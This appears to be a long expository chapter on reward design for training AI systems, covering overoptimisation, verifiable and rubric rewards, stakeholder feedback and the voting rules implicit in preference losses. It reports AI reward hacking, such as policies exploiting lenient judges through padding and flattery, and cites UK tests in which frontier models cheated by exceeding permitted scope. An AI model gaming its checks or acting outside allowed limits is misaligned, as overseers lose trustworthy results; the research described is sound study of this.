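Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure it carefully. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. Smaller reward models learned from its judgments, and the researchers optimised policies against the smaller models while watching the large model's score. They tried reinforcement learning and also best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If d is the square root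 of the divergence from the starting model, the true reward followed these curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. They also found that the drift penalty worked like stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the true reward at any given distance. They suspected that this finding depended on their settings.

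Overoptimisation also occurs in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods well, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality.

More comparisons do help, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the achievable gain grows roughly as

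√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that developers allow. They model responses as random draws from a bell curve, where the best of many draws improves only slowly as the number of draws increases. In their experiments, reward models learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the peak true reward closely followed √log M. That 500-fold increase raises √log M by only about 40%. Doubling it from its value at 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion.

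The practical advice is to let K grow with the logarithm of M. A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The exact curve is less certain than the diminishing returns, because plain log M fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. A 70-billion-parameter model again replaced human annotators, who might produce a different curve.

### Raters who reward what looks good

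Aouad and colleagues also tried noisy judgments, in which about a third of the labels changed, and the trend remained. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many comparisons. Mistakes that annotators share are worse, because a reward model learns them as part of the goal. If tired annotators usually pick the longer answer, the model learns to reward length, and collecting more comparisons from them strengthens that bias.

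*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists response length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases among the things reward models tend to pick up. Live user ratings can similarly teach a model to flatter users. Developers try to remove the obvious cases, for example by matching the lengths of preferred and rejected responses. But they can only correct for biases they have thought of, and correcting one may not be enough. In the 2024 work on direct preference methods, adjusting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

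### Checking answers instead of judging them

These weaknesses help explain why developers have returned to hand-written rewards for much of the training of reasoning models since 2025. A maths problem may have a known answer, and a programming task can come with unit tests, small programs that check whether code gives the right output. The reward is then 1 for passing and 0 for failing, which researchers call a verifiable reward.

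An influential example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its experimental model, R1-Zero, was trained with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Neither reward assessed the reasoning itself. The model produced 16 responses to each question, and each response was scored by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are correct and all use the right format, a correct response scores about +1.7 and an incorrect one about −0.6, so training makes the correct responses more likely.

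R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training.

The written reward also had gaps. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese, but the reward did not penalize either problem. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek added another written term to the reward, the share of words in the target language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

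To train R1, DeepSeek used written checks for reasoning and learned reward models for general requests that have no answer key. It trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 comparisons labeled by another of its language models. DeepSeek introduced these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

### Rubrics and written principles

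Much useful work falls between a maths problem and a matter of taste. A good answer to a medical question has no single correct wording, but a doctor could list what it should contain. In rubric-based training, each prompt comes with such a list, and a language model acting as judge decides which criteria the response meets. The reward is

(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all the criteria).

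Suppose the rubric for a question about chest pain has three criteria: telling the person to call an ambulance (weight 1), asking when the pain started (0.7) and explaining likely tests (0.3). A response that meets the first and last earns 1.3/2 = 0.65. A unit test is a rubric with one criterion and a program as the judge.

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, based on a reference answer, and used the rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter model. Compared with training on a judge's marks out of ten, rubrics improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7% on a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. In a separate comparison on HealthBench, the model scored 35.9% when trained with rubrics generated with reference answers, 34.8% with rubrics written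 by people, 32.0% with rubrics generated without reference answers, and 23.9% with plain marks.

Rubrics written for each prompt did better than one generic rubric for all prompts. Showing the judge the whole rubric and letting it choose an overall mark did better than using fixed numerical weights. As with driving rewards, people could more easily say what mattered than how much.

The 31% may overstate the improvement, because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards during training and graded the HealthBench answers. A policy that had learned to produce answers GPT-4o-mini scores highly would have looked better than it was. The multiple-choice questions mostly avoid this problem, and the gain there was much smaller.

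Rubric rewards have roots in constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022. This method uses the same short list of general principles, the constitution, for every prompt. The model first criticises and rewrites its own responses using the principles, then trains on the rewritten versions. Next, a model compares pairs of new responses according to the principles, and its choices replace the human comparisons in RLHF. People still write the principles, but a learned system interprets them and scores the responses.

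### How models game written checks

A policy can exploit a rubric by finding responses that the judge wrongly passes, or by satisfying a list of criteria that leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. At regular intervals, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same responses against the same rubrics. The researchers then took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three stronger models rejected.

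| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, most of the policy's apparent improvement by the end of training came from credit the judge gave wrongly. Performance on HealthBench peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the training reward kept rising. The most common judging error was to pass a response that met only part of a criterion, such as naming one of two required drugs. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many.

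Using a better judge didn't fix the flaws in the rubrics. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three strong models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

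Mahmoud and colleagues think the balance of the rubrics is a likely cause. About 90% of the weight went to including something, and only 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer needs is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. Their evidence for this explanation is correlational, all the judges were language models, and they trained each configuration only once. Still, the result supports the original argument for learned rewards, because an overall judgment caught faults that nobody had written down.

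Other researchers are trying to detect this kind of gaming during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from a different model family score responses every 20 steps. The warning sign is a growing gap between the two judges' scores, since a judge that is always slightly generous would produce a constant gap. *Judging the Judges* (2026) instead uses several judges together to provide the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge to study how policies learn to exploit them, and it lists flattery, self-praise and padding as typical tricks.

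Automated checks can fail too. The UK government's AI Security Institute examined models' behaviour in its cybersecurity tests, and counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or took a prohibited action. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five leading models cheated. When asked afterwards, they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. The Institute hadn't prompted them to cheat, and its automated monitor may have missed some cases. The tests used finished models, so they don't show how often cheating earned reward during training. But if reward had depended only on reaching the goal, the shortcuts would have earned it.

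### What to write and what to learn

Learned objectives replaced written ones to a greater extent in chatbots of the early 2020s than in recent reasoning models. Written checks have taken over where success is easy to verify, and rubrics combine the two approaches. It is therefore useful to choose between learning and writing separately for each part of an objective, and the evidence so far suggests the following division.

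| Part of the objective | What to do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Results that a program can check | Write the check, and cover the permitted methods as well as the result | A learned score adds errors that training can exploit |
| Firm limits, such as forbidden actions | Write them, and where possible enforce them outside the reward | Comparisons may include no rare disasters, and a weighted sum can trade a limit away |
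| Requirements that experts can list for a task | Write a rubric that includes faults to avoid, and use a strong judge | Specific criteria help, but weak judges and one-sided lists invite gaming |
| The balance between known outcomes | Write the terms and learn the weights | People rank outcomes more reliably than they set numbers |
| Qualities such as tone or natural movement | Learn them from comparisons, and limit how far training goes | People recognise these qualities but struggle to define them |
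| Situations that nobody foresaw | Keep the system uncertain, and let people stop or correct it | Neither the written terms nor the data cover them |

For a medical assistant, this might mean a written ban on prescribing, a rubric from doctors for each type of question, and comparisons from patients to judge whether the explanations are clear. The developers would also need to know when to stop training. They can't rely on a rising training reward for this, because in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments it was still at or near its highest when training ended, even where quality had peaked much earlier. They should set aside some judgments that training never uses, including overall judgments made without the rubric, and stop when those no longer improve.

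## Deciding whose judgments count and how to collect them

Developers need people's judgments both to train a system and to decide when to stop training, so they have to choose whom to ask. For a self-driving car, these people could include passengers, pedestrians and regulators. Knox and colleagues expect the right weight for each group's judgments to differ from one context to another, even for the same car. Designers could write several rewards for different contexts, or a single reward that takes the context as an input. As of 2021, Knox and colleagues had found no research on how to measure whether a reward fits its stakeholders' interests.

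### Annotators, users and people affected

Three groups are easy to confuse: annotators, who supply judgments for training; users, who operate the finished system; and affected people, who live with its effects. For a self-driving car, a contractor who compares driving clips is an annotator, a passenger is a user, and a cyclist in the next lane is only affected.

The people who are easiest to ask are often not those with the most to lose. Passengers might give higher ratings to a car that overtakes cyclists closely, since this saves time and doesn't endanger them. Even a representative sample of passengers would have this bias. Similarly, when a landlord asks a language model for help with an eviction letter, the landlord rates the answer, but the tenant who receives the letter does not.

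Developers can recruit annotators from among the people a system affects, or protect those people with written limits on its behavior, perhaps drafted with public input. They can also ask other annotators to imagine being an affected person, such as a cyclist or a tenant. This is inexpensive, but it relies on annotators guessing well about the lives of people unlike themselves.

### How much each person should count

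Suppose a robotaxi company can route its cars in two ways, and the choice affects equal numbers of passengers and residents. On a scale from 0 to 1, fast routing through side streets gives each passenger a utility of 0.9 and each resident 0.3, while quiet routing along main roads gives each passenger 0.6 and each resident 0.5.

With equal weights, fast routing wins with an average of 0.60 against 0.55. The case for equal weights is that nobody has to decide whose interests matter more. But they give someone who takes one ride a year as much influence as someone who lives beside the road.

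Weighting people by their stake would correct this. If residents count double, quiet routing wins 0.53 to 0.50. Weighting makes most sense when everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1, because that scale hides how much each person stands to gain or lose. Someone then has to measure the stakes. Knox and colleagues suggest money as the common unit. The reward would then be the expected change in net profit across all stakeholders, with willingness to pay standing in for outcomes that have no price. But willingness to pay depends on wealth, so a rich street would count for more than a poor one with the same noise. People who know how developers will use their answers also have a reason to exaggerate.

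The company could also give priority to whoever is badly served. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, combine this with fixed weights in one measure of welfare, which in simplified form is

J = w₁h(u₁) + w₂h(u₂) + …, where h(u) = u^ρ/ρ, or log u if ρ = 0.

Each person has a utility u and a fixed weight w. At ρ = 1, J is an ordinary weighted average. At lower values of ρ, a gain counts for more when it goes to someone with lower utility, and if ρ is negative enough, the best option is the one that gives its worst-off person the highest utility. With equal weights and ρ = 0, a passenger and a resident together score log 0.9 + log 0.3 = −1.31 under fast routing and log 0.6 + log 0.5 = −1.20 under quiet routing, so quiet routing wins despite its lower average utility.

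The argument for this priority is that the average can be good even when the system serves some people badly. But the priority relies on 0.3 meaning the same for a resident as for a passenger. At a very low ρ, a tiny gain for one person who dislikes every option can also outweigh large gains for everyone else.

### Who has given feedback so far

OpenAI's early instruction-following model learned from about 40 contractors, and Anthropic's public Helpful and Harmless dataset came from 115 annotators. Later projects tried to include a wider range of people.

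In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). The participants first described their values and what they wanted from a language model. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, many about values or controversial subjects. They largely agreed that qualities such as factual accuracy mattered, rating their importance at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They were much more divided on how important it was for a model to reflect their values (average 54, standard deviation 26). The preferences they stated in the survey correlated only weakly with what they later said about the responses they chose, so asking people for general principles is a poor substitute for showing them responses.

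PRISM included samples meant to match the British and American censuses, and Kirk and colleagues set quotas for other regions. Even so, participants were disproportionately White, Western and educated. All spoke English and came through one online recruitment platform.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts in a local language and chose among four responses. One was a default response from Meta's Llama model, and the researchers selected the other three to include a balanced answer and two that expressed opposing values. They focused on two contrasts from the World Values Survey: traditional against secular values, and "survival" values, such as economic and physical security, against self-expression.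 Most people's choices averaged near the middle, but every country had many people on each side of both contrasts.

The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts, and a GPT-4o judge scored the answers on the same contrasts. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side. The models matched only 41% of people's preferences, even though the calculation counts everyone who scored at least as high as the models' lowest scores on both contrasts. But the main analysis leaves out every choice of the Llama default, which may make people look further from the models than they are. The finding that people varied more than the models did is more certain than the exact percentage.

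For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity, helpfulness, stereotyping, sensitivity and emotional awareness. About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases. This figure sounds more dramatic than it is, because it counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as different ratings. Three people choosing at random would differ 96% of the time.

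Groups also differed on average. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% higher for emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants 44% higher than White participants. (These figures come from an ordinal regression, which normally describes changes in the odds of a higher rating, not points on the scale.)

People within a group disagreed a lot too. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. For judgments of whether an answer was toxic, it was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each of the groups compared, and 0.38 for both men and women. Balancing a sample by gender, politics and ethnicity therefore captures only part of the variation.

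### Offering people real alternatives

A comparison can reveal a disagreement only if the responses differ on the point at issue. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, adding more annotators can't reveal this difference.

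Developers usually get candidate responses by running a model several times with some randomness. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, only 15% of sets of four such responses included at least one that leaned traditional, and 30% included at least one that leaned towards survival values. If every prompt were alike, 15% would mean that each response had about a 4% chance of leaning traditional, since 1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15. More randomness didn't reliably help, because it can change a response's wording without changing its values.

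The proposed solution is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely to appear in the same set. A simple way to do this is to ask the model for all four responses at once and tell it that they should represent diverse values. This raised the two figures to 60% and 53%. If each response has a 4% chance of being traditional, independent sampling would need about 22 responses to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one.

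Zhang and colleagues also tested whether this made preferences easier to learn. They used PRISM's prompts to try to train models towards each of the four values. With PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, the fine-tuned models beat their starting versions only about half the time, no better than chance. With negatively correlated responses from a single model, they won about 70–90% of the time. The experiment shows that the new responses contained information that the original ones lacked. It does not show that people would be happier with the trained models, because GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses and judged the results.

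The researchers then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, compared with one person per prompt in PRISM, so researchers can see directly how people disagree about the same responses.

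### Ratings, scales and what to keep

PRISM's participants rated responses by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. Kirk and colleagues preferred ratings to simple choices partly because ratings show how strongly people feel. Researchers can also turn ratings into rankings, but not the reverse. But ratings take more thought and are noisier, and two people with the same opinion of a response may rate it 70 and 50.

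Developers then have to decide how much of this detail to keep. Ali and colleagues trained seven models on different versions of their toxicity ratings and measured how much each version reduced toxicity compared with no training. The table gives the combined results.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating, on five points | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
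| Every rating, merged into three points | −0.225 |
| Every non-neutral rating, merged into two points | −0.198 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| The first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and a five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than a two-point scale. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful information. But averaging, which also removes the disagreement by leaving one number per answer, worked nearly as well as keeping every rating. The weaker results seem to come from ignoring the minority's ratings altogether. Raters agreed in only about 15% of cases, so the set with full agreement was very small, which alone might explain its poor result.

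The comparison of scales has a similar complication, because everyone used a five-point scale and the researchers merged the categories afterwards, dropping neutral answers from the two-point version. The 22% therefore measures what was lost by merging and dropping answers. People might answer differently if they saw only two options.

Toxicity is a questionable measure of how well a model reflects varied opinions. GPT-4o-mini scored it and agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but men and women had judged the same answers differently, so a lower score on a single scale may suit some raters better than others. The choice of raters affected the models less than the choice between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote, but training on women's ratings still gave toxicity scores about 3.5 percentage points lower than training on men's. All the prompts concerned gender, so the sizes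 of these effects may differ for other subjects.

### How many questions to ask each person

Many preference datasets don't link one person's answers to each other. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what this conceals. Suppose half the answers favour each of two responses. At least three quite different populations would produce this result:

| Population | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees with themselves | People who would choose "neither" if allowed |
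|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choices are pure noise | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal camps have firm views | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Developers could average out noise in people's judgments, but they might want to serve two firm camps separately. If people have no clear preference, the system could ask what they need. Developers can't use single, forced choices to tell these cases apart, no matter how many they collect.

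Putting the same question to some people twice reveals how much of the disagreement is lasting. Let a person's average answer run from −1, if they always choose one response, to 1, if they always choose the other. The variance of these averages across the population is τ, and

(how often two people disagree) − (how often one person's two answers disagree) = τ/2.

If people split into two equal camps and never change their answers, the difference is 0.5 − 0, so τ = 1. The same test would show whether mistakes or firm disagreement explain the earlier example, in which 73% of comparisons favour one response. In either case, two people would disagree 2 × 0.73 × 0.27 ≈ 39% of the time. If everyone shares a preference but sometimes chooses by mistake, a person asked twice would also give different answers 39% of the time. If 73% firmly prefer one response and 27% the other, nobody would change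 their answer.

Asking the same question repeatedly can't separate noise from indifference, because people without a preference also change their answers. Letting people choose "neither" helps distinguish the two. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data, and they assume that a person's views are the only link between their first and second answers. In practice, people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make noise look like conviction.

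Anonymous comparisons also leave average utility uncertain, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues explain in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025). Suppose 32% of people value response A above B by 4 units, while 68% value B above A by 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model with η = 1, their choices split almost evenly, as they would if everyone were indifferent between the two, even though A's average utility is about 0.6 higher. The worst-case loss from this kind of limited information is called distortion.

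To give priority to the people a system serves badly, developers also need to know how preferences vary from person to person. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both responses have the same average utility, but a rule that multiplies people's utilities favours the first. One comparison per person doesn't give developers enough information to apply such a rule.

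Asking each person two questions can reveal differences between populations that one question per person would miss. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each voter gives a weight to every feature of a response and chooses the response with the higher weighted total. In one population, half the people might want blunt, detailed answers and half might want gentle, brief ones. In another, half might want blunt, brief answers and half might want gentle, detailed ones. If the weights are equally strong, every voter has an exact opposite, so any single comparison splits both populations evenly. Asking each person one question about tone and another about length would show the difference.

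Ge and colleagues prove that one comparison per voter is enough to find the average weights, but not how the weights vary between voters. Two comparisons per voter are enough to recover the whole distribution, under what Halpern and colleagues call mild structural conditions. This result assumes linear preferences, and real preferences may not be weighted sums of known features. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can also provide more information, as can recording how long they take to choose, which can indicate how strongly they feel.

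### How interfaces change the answers

How developers ask a question can also influence the answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues studied this with a simple delivery game. A vehicle lost one point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules and then compared short paths.

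People can reasonably compare a vehicle's paths in at least two ways. They can add up the points earned so far, as most reward-learning methods assume, or they can consider regret, which is how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best ones available. A vehicle that collects coins while driving away from its destination can score well and still have high regret.

The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one method or the other:

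- **Showing the numbers.** Displaying each path's points or regret shifted people's choices towards that measure, even though nobody told them to use it.
- **Training people first.** Teaching participants to calculate either measure also worked within the same game. When they moved to a different game, the training still had an effect for points but not for regret. The researchers suspect fatigue, and people without training were already close to using regret.
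- **Rewording the question.** This had significant effects only for some measures and settings.

More consistent answers didn't always produce a better reward. Training people to judge by regret led to learned rewards that more often produced near-optimal behaviour. Training them to count points made their choices fit the assumed model better, but the rewards learned from those choices did comparatively poorly.

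Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that developers should treat human feedback like survey answers, which depend on the questionnaire as well as on people's views. They also cite evidence that annotators sometimes override their own judgment when they believe their answers will teach a system how to behave. The researchers could check their results in the delivery game because they had set the true reward themselves. Contested moral questions have no comparable reference, so it would be hard to tell whether training had helped annotators express themselves more clearly or had changed what they were expressing.

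### Spending a labelling budget

Human judgments are expensive, so developers increasingly have a language model predict what people would choose. These predictions are better for some people than for others. Ding and colleagues' method, from October 2026, decides which predictions to replace with real answers. It gives each person a utility equal to 1 minus the average squared error in their labels, and repeatedly buys the answer that would add most to the welfare measure J. The value of asking person i one more question is roughly

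(expected error removed) × wᵢ × (uᵢ + 0.5)^(ρ − 1).

With ρ = −5, removing the same amount of error is worth about 1.8 times as much for a person whose utility is 0.77 as for one at 0.90. The fixed weight instead favours people who matter especially to the application. For instance, a tutoring company might give extra weight to students who prefer guiding questions to short answers. Those students may already be well served, so favouring them can conflict with giving priority to people with lower utility.

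In their experiments, Ding and colleagues chose a random 10% of people as a target group and bought answers to 20% of the comparisons. With ρ = 1, doubling the target group's weight raised the accuracy of its labels by 9 to 10 percentage points. But it used over a third of the budget and left the worst-served people with less accurate labels. Lowering ρ to −5 reversed some of that harm, but the target group gained less.

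Training on the resulting labels achieved 75–86% of the improvement that using correct labels throughout would have produced, compared with 50–59% for an earlier selection method. The advantage over that method was small, averaging between 0.3 and 0.5 percentage points. Changing the priorities made even less difference after training. Across four settings of the weights and ρ, each measure for people included in the training data varied by at most 0.13 points, whether it covered everyone, the target group or the worst-served tenth.

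These training results come from synthetic people whose preferences were already recorded, so nobody had to be recruited or persuaded to answer. In a small additional test, 13 human raters judged how well responses suited the profiles and ranked the new method's responses above those from random selection, but they were judging on behalf of imaginary users.

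## How the standard training loss settles disagreement

Extra labels from people who are badly served help them only if those labels change the learned reward. RLHF usually fits one reward model to everybody's comparisons by minimising the logistic loss, even when people want different things. In the ideal case, the scores that minimise this loss rank responses by the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule.

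### A population that disagrees

Suppose 100 people compare three responses, A, B and C, to the same prompt, and each person always chooses the response they prefer. Fifty-five rank A over B over C, and the other 45 rank B over C over A. The table shows how often each response wins.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
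| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 |

A beats both rivals in head-to-head votes, so it is the majority winner. A response's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against a randomly drawn rival. B is well ahead on this measure because everyone prefers it to C.

Minimising the logistic loss on these comparisons gives B a score of 1.52 and A 0.99, with C fixed at 0. B therefore gets a higher reward than the majority winner. If the starting model gave all three responses equally often, the trained policy would give B 55% of the time at λ = 1 and 93% at λ = 0.2.

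These scores predict the individual contests poorly. They imply that B beats A 63% of the time, when the actual figure is 45%, and that B beats C 82% of the time, when the actual figure is 100%. But those two predictions average 72.5%, which is exactly B's Borda score, and the averages for A and C also match their Borda scores. No set of scores could fit all three contests, and the best compromise matches every response's average but not the individual results.

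### Why the reward follows the Borda score

The general result is that the reward that minimises the logistic loss ranks responses by Borda score. This assumes that developers have unlimited comparisons, that every pair of responses comes up equally often, and that each response can take any score regardless of the others.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Let P(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z. The average loss from comparing the two is

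−P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(z, y) log σ(r(z) − r(y)).

Differentiating this with respect to r(y) gives σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z), the predicted win rate minus the actual one. At the minimum, these differences must cancel out over all of y's rivals, so

sum of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all rivals z = sum of P(y, z) over all rivals z.

The right-hand side is y's Borda score multiplied by the number of rivals. Now add ½ to both sides, as if y had also tied with itself. Since σ(0) = ½, the left-hand side becomes f(r(y)), where

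f(t) = sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z, including y.

This function is the same for every response and always increases with t, so one response has a higher score than another exactly when its Borda score is higher.

The proof also requires the loss to have a minimum at finite scores. If one response won every comparison, raising its score would always reduce the loss further. A small penalty on large scores ensures that a minimum exists, without changing the ranking.

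The central equation dates back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, restated the result for RLHF and extended it beyond disagreement between people. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the judge's identity or the instructions. For example, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset combines comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness. A reward model trained on all of them has to settle conflicts between the two aims, and in the ideal case it also does this by Borda score.

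Direct preference optimisation minimises the same loss, so it doesn't avoid the result. A fully flexible policy would raise responses' probabilities in Borda order.

### The case for B and the case against

B is arguably a good choice, because nobody ranks it last, while 45 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring broad acceptability over depth of support, so it tends to pick compromises and mark down responses that divide people. Developers may want that for a chatbot that must give everyone the same answer.

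The 55 people who prefer A can reasonably object, however, that they are a majority and lose because of C, a response that nobody ranks first. Without C, the Borda scores would be 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B, and the reward would favour A. C is in the comparison only because a language model happened to generate it, so the way developers sample responses helps determine which group's preferred response gets the higher reward.

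Another old objection to Borda's rule is that it favours bland options. A film review with strong opinions may delight half its readers but annoy the rest, and so lose to a plot summary that nobody minds. Training on such a reward could make a model's writing duller even if most individual readers would like something sharper.

Borda's rule can produce a compromise only if the candidates include one. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' comparisons. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Because the comparisons don't record how much each customer cares, the assistant learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and seriously harms the students who need the money. Switching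 to majority voting wouldn't help, since it is the same as Borda's rule when there are only two options.

People may also have a reason to lie. If 36 of A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's Borda score would fall to 0.545, and A would win with 0.55. Siththaranjan and colleagues use known results about voting to show that annotators can have this incentive in general. To change the result by lying, annotators need some knowledge of how others will answer, which a contractor labelling random pairs is unlikely to have. An organised group of users rating a public chatbot might find it easier.

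Developers may not realise that they are choosing a voting rule. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that preference-learning objectives apply such rules even when their designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's views.

### Taking the majority's label first

Some developers collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. This changes the voting rule, though it looks like routine noise removal. Each response then wins either all or none of its comparisons with a given rival, so its Borda score is the share of rivals it beats in a majority vote. Ranking responses by this share is Copeland's rule, which A. H. Copeland proposed in 1951. In the example, A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A now gets the highest reward.

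Copeland's rule ignores the size of a majority. A's 55–45 win over B counts as much as B's unanimous win over C. If six of A's supporters moved to the other camp, A would lose both of its contests 51 to 49 and drop from first place to last. Under Borda's rule, A's score would fall from 0.55 to 0.49, and it would stay in second place. Such a large change in ranking is hard to defend when only six people have changed sides, especially when the labels come from a small sample.

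The switch to Copeland's rule is complete only if developers ask enough people about each pair to identify the true majority. With one label per pair, the rule remains Borda's. With three randomly chosen people per pair, A would win the majority label against B about 57% of the time, and B would still have the highest reward. A would overtake B only with about 19 or more people per pair. Many datasets that use majority labels probably apply something between the two rules, depending on the labelling budget.

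### Near-copies

Because the Borda score depends on the set of rivals, adding more versions of an existing response can change the winner. Suppose the model also generates eight paraphrases of A, and people split evenly when they compare any two versions of A. Each version now has ten rivals. It ties with eight and gets 55% against each of B and C, so its Borda score is (8 × 0.5 + 0.55 + 0.55)/10 = 0.51. B gets 45% against each of the nine versions of A and beats C every time, so its score is (9 × 0.45 + 1)/10 = 0.505. The winner changes from B to A, although nobody's preferences have changed.

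Eight paraphrases of B would also put A ahead, by 0.55 to 0.545, so the effect isn't simply a bonus for the response with the most copies. B led because it beat C unanimously, and in both cases the copies make comparisons with C a smaller part of the total.

Language models are likely to produce this kind of imbalance. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few answers, each of which can appear in many wordings. Developers can easily delete exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to identify.

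Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define what it would take to be safe from this problem. If a new response is close enough to an existing one, the two should get almost the same score, and no other score should move by more than a small amount. They prove that the standard loss fails this test and propose a weighted version that passes it. The weight w(y) is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to y than to any other candidate. The main part of the loss is then

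−(sum of w(y) w(z) P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all pairs).

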